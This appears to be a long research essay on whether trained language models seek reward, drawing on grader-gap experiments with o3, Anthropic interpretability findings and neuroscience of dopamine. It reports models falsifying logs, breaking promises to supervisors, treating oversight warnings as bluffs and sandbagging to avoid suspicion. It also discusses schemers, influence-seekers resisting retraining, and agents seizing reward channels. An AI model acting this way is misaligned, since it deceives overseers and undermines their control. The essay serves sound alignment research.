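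In a test where the model had to decide whether to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not simply a result of the model writing more. But more reasoning about reward did not always change what the model did. In another test, the model filled in a private survey about the powers it wanted, and then had to give a copy to a safety board. During training, it considered more and more possibilities for what the test might reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

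A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should finish the task" might want reward for its own sake, or want to avoid retraining. It might instead be using the grader's likely standards as evidence of what the user wants, or it might have already decided to finish the task and be looking for a justification. The wording can also be obscure. Late in training, o3 used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight, and "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for many things connected with testing or deception.

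METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, relied partly on such reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). From the chains of thought and messages of OpenAI's agents, it inferred that they had attacked the company Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how a test was scored, rather than to steal the test's answers.

A model's silence about a grader is not strong evidence either. Metagaming in the log test fell from 54.9% in the late version of o3 to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about oversight. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

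Anthropic has looked for unwritten reasoning about graders by examining its models' activations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarizes the findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for tasks that were easy to exploit and tasks that were not, and this difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

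The steering result is the strongest of these because it suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward. But, as with the functional welfare axis, finding such a representation does not show what the model's goal is. A model could use what it knows about a grader to do the user's task well, to get a high score, or to avoid suspicion. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, got access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, writing that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was apparently trying to satisfy whoever might check its work, even if that lowered its score.

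### Testing a model with hints in the prompt

A further test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes. The simplest way to do this is to put information about the grader in the prompt. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* does this by asking for a number and hinting that a different kind of number would earn more reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either an early version or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, a famously hard-to-read programming language. It also sometimes followed the hint despite a warning in the prompt that people would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

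These results make it unlikely that the model overlooked the user's request. But a model that reasons so much about its tester may be responding to what it thinks the test is for. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. A reward-seeking model could do the same if it expected the real grader to reward loyalty to users, so siding with the user in such a test does not rule out reward-seeking.

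### Opposed beliefs and the grader gap

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. Unlike outcome devaluation, this method changes which action the model expects to produce an outcome, not how much the outcome is worth.

Most of their experiments concerned choices of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with an ordinary loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. The documents described which style OpenAI's grader rewarded, but not how any AI model behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

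At first, the team gave the model only one party's preference at a time, which did not work. One model had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which European Union law favored comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wanted to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

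The team therefore set the grader against a second party, which could be the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. They trained two copies of the same model. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded comprehensions and the other party preferred loops. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences were reversed. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half of them about each party. The measure is

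grader gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. With invented numbers, four models might behave like this:

| Model | Comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops | Comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
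| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Likes comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Ignores the documents | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the effect of a model's usual coding preferences. It also makes a gap of zero ambiguous, because either the model may not pursue what graders reward or it may not have retained the content of the documents.

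Percentage points can be misleading when a feature is very common or very rare. A rise from 90% to 99% and a rise from 46% to 55% are both 9 points, but the first makes cases without the feature ten times rarer. The team therefore also compared the two rates by their log odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), where R is the rate. The first rise is about 2.4 on this scale, and the second is about 0.36.

### Checking the measure

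Before applying the method to o3, the team tried it on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version had a gap in favor of the party it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points for comprehensions when the documents had the grader and users disagree.

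The user-pleasing version did less well, slightly favoring the grader over users on average in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader, that this version had learned its role least well, and that training had still moved it toward users. These explanations are reasonable, but they suggest that a change in the gap is better evidence than its size or sign in a single model. One party's documents may also have been more persuasive than another's, which would affect the gap but not how it changed from one version to the next.

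They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5. This agreed with Redwood's impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had learned to seek reward more strongly. The documents did not mention the cheats, so that model had probably learned more than how to change test files.

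The result for Kimi is less certain. Its gap rose from 0 to 7 points when the documents put the grader in conflict with users. In an earlier check on a smaller model, five repetitions of the same training gave rates that differed by up to 6 points, even though they shared most of their documents. Kimi's 7-point rise could therefore be mostly noise, but a 53-point change almost certainly is not.

### What changed during o3's training

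The team then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap grew over the course of reinforcement learning, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law stayed flat or changed much less.

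This comparison matters because later versions of o3 might simply have been better at learning from documents, in which case all the gaps should have grown. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on tasks where the model had to promise not to use a certain tool. It was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. To finish its task, the model needed a tool, but to get access to the tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The model then broke its promise at these rates:

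| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a separate test that pressured the model to falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so its behavior afterward is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. The larger change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then usually kept its promise, even though the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task done. This fits the model having assumed all along that finishing the task would earn reward, as it usually had in training. It also shows that a model can behave honestly because of what it believes about its grader, so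 a test that found only 9% broken promises would have made this version look trustworthy.

Unlike the coding experiment, the honesty experiment set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership, so there were no gaps between other parties for comparison. The late version might have been better at remembering or applying documents about broken promises. The coding results make this less likely but do not rule it out.

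Another possibility is that the model cared about doing the task correctly and took the grader's standard as the definition of correct. A student may follow a marking scheme for a similar reason, without wanting marks for their own sake. This explanation seems plausible for quotation marks and loops, but less convincing for a broken promise, because the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was deceiving the supervisor.

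On the most worrying interpretation, the late version chose the behavior it expected the grader to reward, but even then it was not trying to take control of its reward signal. Turner's prediction about reward tampering does not rule out that choice.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

These versions of o3 had no safety training and were never used as a product. Safety training seems to have weakened the tendency, since the released o3 followed the hints about numbers less often. But it may also have taught the model to recognize such hints as traps. All the evidence about how the gap changes during reinforcement learning comes from one training run of a model that is now old. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method found no gap in a new model, that might be because the documents had failed.

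They define reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, so a large gap on coding tasks doesn't imply the same behavior everywhere. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist emphasizes this in the 2026 essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same way. Yet nostalgebraist used it almost every day for programming and could not recall it cheating. If it always looked for a hidden grader, it would waste a lot of time on ordinary work, where there is none.

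The essay distinguishes *reflexes* that training instilled from *flexible reward-pursuit* by how each responds to new information. Claude Fable 5, for example, has stylistic habits that probably once pleased an automated judge. A user can convince it that these habits are annoying, and it will explain why they are, but it keeps writing the same way. If it were trying to please the user, or to look good to a judge who consulted the user, it should stop. A model that tries one way of getting a score, fails, and works out another is pursuing something much more flexibly.

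The contrastive experiments provide evidence of flexible pursuit. The late version of o3 changed its behavior when its beliefs changed, whereas a fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both conditions. nostalgebraist accepts that models can adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but thinks they do so mainly in situations that look like graded tasks. In the comments on the essay, a researcher who worked on the o3 studies replied that models also cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming. The two seem to disagree more about how often this happens and how to interpret it than about whether context matters.

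It is also unclear which part of the context matters. Another commenter suggests that models cheat when they work alone for a long time and behave better when a person checks on them often. Graded training tasks usually involve long, unsupervised work, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from everyday experience. An experimenter could give a model long, unsupervised tasks that look like real work, and short, supervised ones that look like exams. If nostalgebraist is right, the model should cheat more on the exam-like tasks.

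Some evidence suggests that how a model represents its grader affects its behavior generally. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports that a model became less aligned when researchers pushed its activations toward a representation of automated grading. This supports the idea that signs of an automated grader can make a model behave worse, although steering is a cruder change than altering one belief.

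### Different motives with the same reward

Even a model that reliably follows its grader could do so for several reasons. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the idea that training strengthens whatever leads a model to behave in ways that training rewards. They call a motive *fit* if it leads to behavior that gives the motive more influence over the model after training. In their simple model of this process, at least three kinds of motive could be as fit as possible:

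- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something else closely connected with being selected, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants some later result, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that it can survive training and pursue that result.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests when coding and pleasing a judge in conversation, which together earn high reward.

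As in Christiano's argument, if the grader makes mistakes, doing what the developers intended usually earns less reward than acting on these motives. But training doesn't necessarily produce the most rewarded motive, because many models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have earned more reward.

A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to learn than many narrow ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Scheming may also be more likely because many long-term goals would lead to it. On the other hand, habits need less reasoning than plans do. Nobody has a reliable way to weigh these considerations, so the behavioral selection model is more useful for listing possible motives than for choosing between them. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that it leaves out how an AI system's motives might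 change as the system reflects on them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first group further. One kind of fitness-seeker wants the most reward over a whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In basic policy-gradient learning, that depends on the *return*, G, which adds up present and future rewards with a discount:

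G = r(now) + γr(next) + γ²r(after that) + …

Suppose a model can have a reward of 1 now or 1.05 at the next step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A model that pursues undiscounted reward would wait, because 1.05 is more than 1. A model that pursues the discounted return would take the reward now, because the later one adds only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 to the return. But language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Both kinds of model would then make the same choices, and the developers could not tell from the rewards which kind they had trained.

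A third kind of fitness-seeker, the *influence-seeker*, wants to go on affecting how the model behaves after release, and will give up reward to do so. One way to detect the difference is an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a model high reward for something harmful or useless. The motives should lead to different choices:

| Motive | In ordinary training | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
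| Wants reward on the episode | Earns high reward | Takes the offer |
| Wants influence after release | Earns high reward | Refuses, to avoid being retrained or replaced |
| Schemes for a later result | Earns high reward | Probably refuses, for the same reason |
| Has a kludge of motives | Earns high reward | Depends on which motives the offer brings out |

So a refusal would not show that a model was safe. If developers trained a model to refuse such offers, they might replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which would be harder to detect. Or the model might just learn to distrust the offers.

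The test also works only if the model believes the offer. In the discussion of the experiment with hints about numbers, one commenter argued that a schemer would not have followed such an obvious hint, because doing so revealed its misbehavior for very little gain, and that the late version of o3 was therefore probably close to a pure reward-seeker. A researcher involved in the work replied that this version had never had safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving. It also considered so many theories about each test that it could hardly have seen an offer as honest.

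The grader gap does not separate these motives either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means, since both make its behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. One could extend their method by adding documents in which scores on a certain kind of task do not affect a model's later training or release. A model that sought high scores only to protect a later aim should then stop favoring the grader on those tasks, while a model that sought them for their own sake should continue.

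If the model did continue, it might still have begun as a schemer. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if a schemer never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other goals may fade from lack of use, leaving reward as the only one.

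## How far dopamine resembles a training reward

People often use animals to predict how AI systems will treat their rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites rats that worked for brain stimulation as a real example of reward tampering. It argues that nothing in principle prevents an advanced system designed to maximize reward from doing something similar. One could equally argue that AI systems will probably leave their rewards alone, since most people don't devote their lives to drugs. Both arguments rely on the assumption that dopamine does for an animal roughly what a grader's score does for a language model.

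| | Dopamine in an animal | Reward in training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal measures | In many neurons, something close to a reward prediction error | A grader's score, which the training method often compares with an expected score |
| When it has an effect | Mostly on later behavior, perhaps also on the present action | Only on later behavior |
| How long it continues | Throughout life | Usually until the developers release the model |
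| Who or what set it | Evolution, through circuits that also respond to the state of the body | The developers, or a grader they chose |
| Whether the learner knows of it beforehand | No | Yes, from pretraining |

A grader's score resembles the monkey's juice more than its dopamine burst, because a correct answer usually gets the same score whether or not anyone expected it. But many training methods subtract an expected score before they change the model. For example, a method may draw four answers to the same prompt and subtract the average score from each. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer counts as +0.25 and the wrong one as −0.75. If all four answers are correct, every difference is 0 and the scores don't change the model, just as a fully expected drop of juice produces no burst. This difference is the closest counterpart of dopamine, and like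 the monkey's prediction error, it is a poor candidate for a goal.

The resemblance is less clear at the moment of action, since researchers disagree about how far dopamine bursts drive movement. Results for decisions about sights and sounds are mixed. According to a 2024 review, *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*, manipulating dopamine neurons did not change the visual decision an animal was about to make, but manipulating their axons at the back of the striatum did change auditory decisions. The review finds stronger evidence that dopamine affects learning. In people, *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (2026) found that a reach already under way sped up after a positive prediction error and slowed after a negative one. This suggests that dopamine acts quickly, although the link to dopamine relies on other studies of prediction errors.

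A language model's score cannot have a fast effect of this kind, because the grader produces it after the answer. While answering, the model can respond only to its prediction of the score or to earlier scores included in its input.

### A learning system and a steering system

An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes Steven Byrnes's theory of how the brain turns reward into desires. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies rewards for things like food, warmth and company. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out with little useful knowledge. Over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, forms plans and estimates how good they are.

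The steering subsystem has no concept of a salty cracker or an admired colleague, so it can't respond directly to a plan that involves one. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns *thought assessors*, circuits that predict from a person's thoughts how the steering subsystem is about to react. When someone thinks of eating a salty cracker, one assessor predicts salt. The steering subsystem gets information directly from the body, so it can make the thought attractive when the body lacks salt. This would explain why rats approached the salt lever the first time they needed salt.

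Reward in the brain can depend partly on what the animal has learned, whereas in textbook reinforcement learning it doesn't depend on the learner's beliefs. Songbirds provide some evidence for this. When a young bird sings, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song it remembers from an older bird. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

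Asterisk also reports that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had produced an elaborate set of rewards there and a more uniform learning system elsewhere. But much of the theory is still speculative. Byrnes predicts hundreds or thousands of thought assessors, and finding them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

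### Why the pull toward wireheading should be weak

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares a brain of this kind to an agent with desires and a simple-minded demon that edits them. When a reward is better or worse than expected, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about more or less desirable. The agent makes the plans, and it judges them by the desires it has at the time. From this picture, Byrnes derives a weak desire for reward:

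1. People can want only what they have a concept of, and children have concepts of candy and friends long before they have a concept of a reward signal.
2. When candy brings an unexpected reward, the thought of candy becomes attractive, because it comes just before the reward. The signal itself comes too late to get much of the credit.
3. Once someone expects the reward from candy, there is no error left. If they later learn that candy produces a certain signal in the brain, nothing makes the signal attractive as well. This is the same effect as blocking in rats.
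4. People choose the plan that attracts them most. Learning that an electrode would produce an enormous reward changes what they predict, but does not by itself change what they want.
5. Sometimes a reward is surprisingly good while they happen to be thinking about feeling good. That thought then becomes attractive too, alongside many others.

Suppose candy gives a reward of 1 and someone already values it at 1. When they learn about the signal, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the signal gains no value. Then one day, while they are thinking about both the candy and the pleasure, the candy is unusually good and gives 1.2. The error is 0.2. If that error is split equally between the two thoughts, they now value candy at 1.1 and pleasure at 0.1.

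Byrnes calls this a *weak wireheading drive*, meaning that the person wants more reward, other things being equal. Someone with a *strong* wireheading drive would care about nothing else. He roughly equates the human drive with a desire to feel good, although he doubts that pleasure and the reward signal are exactly the same.

A weak drive can become much stronger with experience. If the same person tried an electrode that gave a reward of 10 while they were thinking only about the pleasure, the error would be 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. As Byrnes notes in *Reward button alignment*, people become addicted to drugs by trying them, not by learning that they exist. People can also foresee addiction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, and calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*.

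The theory can therefore explain both the rats that pressed for stimulation and the people who never try it. This makes it harder to test, unless someone can specify in advance how much experience turns a weak drive into a strong one.

### A planner that works out where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, expect a capable planner to pursue reward more directly. Suppose people send an agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave it to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because the reward has always arrived when someone sent it. The reward will also arrive if the agent takes over the sending.

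This is a serious problem for an agent that chooses whichever plan it predicts will bring the most reward. The agent Byrnes describes could make the same prediction and not act on it, because it chooses plans based on its present desires. So the disagreement is partly about how the agent is built.

Byrnes accepts that the longer an agent keeps learning, the more closely its desires tend to match the reward function, including the function's mistakes. He regards wireheading as a special case of this. Turning off the learning of new desires would prevent it, but he thinks this has its own dangers. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that as an agent discovers new things about the world, what it learned earlier about good and bad may no longer mean the same thing.

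Byrnes also thinks someone could deliberately build a single-minded agent by removing its other drives and letting it watch a person press a button that rewards it. A few presses would be enough, just as one delicious meal is enough to make a person plan a return to the restaurant. He expects such an agent to want the button pressed, and to seize the button if it could. He can't say whether it would insist on a person pressing the button, accept a robot, or build more buttons. Even this agent might learn to want the visible press rather than the reward signal that follows it.

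### Rewards that respond only to behavior

Byrnes is more worried about what an agent learns when its reward depends only on what others can observe. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that the learner can't distinguish being punished for lying from being punished for getting caught lying.

Suppose honesty earns 0, a lie that the grader misses earns 1, and a lie that it catches earns −5. If the grader catches 80% of lies, lying earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8 on average. A model should therefore learn to be honest unless it can predict which lies will succeed, in which case it will do best by telling only those lies.

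Developers could set traps that are certain to catch the model misbehaving, but Byrnes doubts that this would change what it wants. A prisoner who is caught several times while trying to escape still wants to leave. He learns which attempts fail, and if a riot leaves the gate open, he will probably walk out.

People often behave well when nobody could catch them. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it vaporize a planet of happy aliens, and nobody else would know. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant. On his account, human rewards respond to thoughts as well as behavior, and a grader that scores only a model's output can't reproduce this.

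Byrnes at first attributed the difference partly to the brain, which he thinks stops revising its sense of compassion when no other person is present. He later decided that this explanation was misleading. It matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy. Stopping the revisions alone would produce things like phobias. A reward that responds to thoughts isn't always safer either. A reward for curiosity also responds to thoughts, and Byrnes thinks it makes the problem worse.

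He mainly has in mind future AI systems that learn as the brain does. In 2025, he thought language models still got most of their abilities from pretraining, and that training on human ratings was too limited to have this effect. He was more concerned about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which had already produced models that lied and cheated.

His argument gives a reason to expect some pressure toward hidden misbehavior, but he admits that it isn't conclusive, since training doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy. The Anthropic experiment in which permission to cheat reduced other bad behavior also suggests that what a model learns from unpunished misbehavior depends on how it understands that behavior.

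### Evolution and the needs of the body

Reproduction is another candidate for an animal's goal, since natural selection favored animals that left descendants. On this view, cheese is only a means to the mouse's real goal. But reproduction comes too late for a young animal to learn how to behave from it. Selection produced circuits that reward more immediate things, such as food, warmth and play, and animals learn from these rewards to want particular foods, places and companions.

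Selection for reproduction can therefore fail to produce a desire for it in two ways. The circuits may reward something that does not lead to descendants, as when people have sex with contraception. Or the animal may learn to want something other than what the circuits reward, as the mouse may have come to want the corner.

Turner used evolution as an example of selecting for a result without producing a desire for it. How well the example applies to AI depends on what we compare training to. If training is like evolution, people are trained systems that mostly do not pursue what training selected for. If training is like learning during a lifetime, evolution is more like the developer who writes the reward function. The relevant question is then whether people pursue their own reward signals, and people's use of contraception is no evidence about that. The second comparison seems closer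 to reinforcement learning in language models, because a grader scores a model's answers during training, whereas no animal learns from a signal that counts its descendants.

Hamidi and Deacon describe surviving long enough to replicate as an organism's terminal goal, and states such as a stable temperature as instrumental goals. This reasonably describes what bodily drives are for. But an agent normally gives up an instrumental goal once it no longer serves the final one, and a neutered dog still wants food and warmth. By the behavioral tests for goals, the dog is not pursuing reproduction. Hamidi and Deacon also deny that evolution optimizes any fixed objective, so "evolution's goal" seems better understood as a function that the dog's reward circuits acquired than as something the dog wants.

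Keeping the body working is a more plausible goal for an animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as a reduction in the distance from the body's setpoints, as Juechems and Summerfield later did. Keramati and Gutkin also allow this distance to grow faster than the deficit, and in one version it is the deficit squared. A unit of food then gives a reward of 3² − 2² = 5 to an animal that is 3 units short of food, but only 2² − 1² = 3 to one that is 2 units short, so food is more rewarding to the hungrier animal.

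They prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the body as close as possible to its setpoints, with later deviations discounted too. The discounting is essential. Suppose an animal is at a distance of 4 from its setpoint and can either go straight there or first let the distance grow to 6. Going straight earns 4. The detour earns −2 and then 6, which also adds to 4, so without discounting the animal would have no reason to avoid a detour that might kill it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns only −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4.

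The proof does not show whether the animal wants reward or a stable body, since both goals favor the same behavior. The two goals can favor different behavior when the brain misjudges what the body needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an animal estimates from taste how much a food will help its body, and very tasty food can make it overeat. This suggests that the reward system's function is to keep the body stable, while the animal itself may be pursuing the taste.

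Researchers can build artificial agents with needs of this kind. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the same approach to agents whose environment includes the state of a body. But a language model has nothing comparable to hunger, so an experimenter can't make correct answers less rewarding by satiating the model.

### From animals to models

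A signal can strengthen behavior without becoming what the learner pursues, and this is the clearest lesson from animals that applies to models. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum works this way in mice, as did the reward for the coin in CoinRun. Models, like animals, also need to be tested without feedback.

Self-stimulation is much weaker evidence about what models will do. Researchers implanted the electrodes, and the rats kept learning from the stimulation. If a released model changed its own score, its parameters would usually stay the same, so it could not become addicted as a rat might. It could still try to change the score because of a goal it had learned during training.

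People's restraint is not very reassuring either. On Byrnes's account, it depends largely on the order in which they learn things, since they come to value candy and friends before they have heard of a reward signal. A language model already knows about graders when reinforcement learning begins. But pretraining also gives it concepts of honesty, helpfulness and finishing a task, and it could come to value these just as early. Byrnes warns in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that one cannot extrapolate from language models to brain-like systems, and extrapolating from brains to language models calls for just as much caution.

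Researchers could test whether the order matters in models by pretraining a model on text that never mentions graders, making two copies, and training both by reinforcement learning on the same tasks and rewards. One copy would read documents about its grader before this training, and the other only afterward. Researchers could then measure the grader gap in each copy with further documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. If the goals a learner acquires first tend to prevent later ones from forming, the copy that read about its grader afterward should have the smaller gap.
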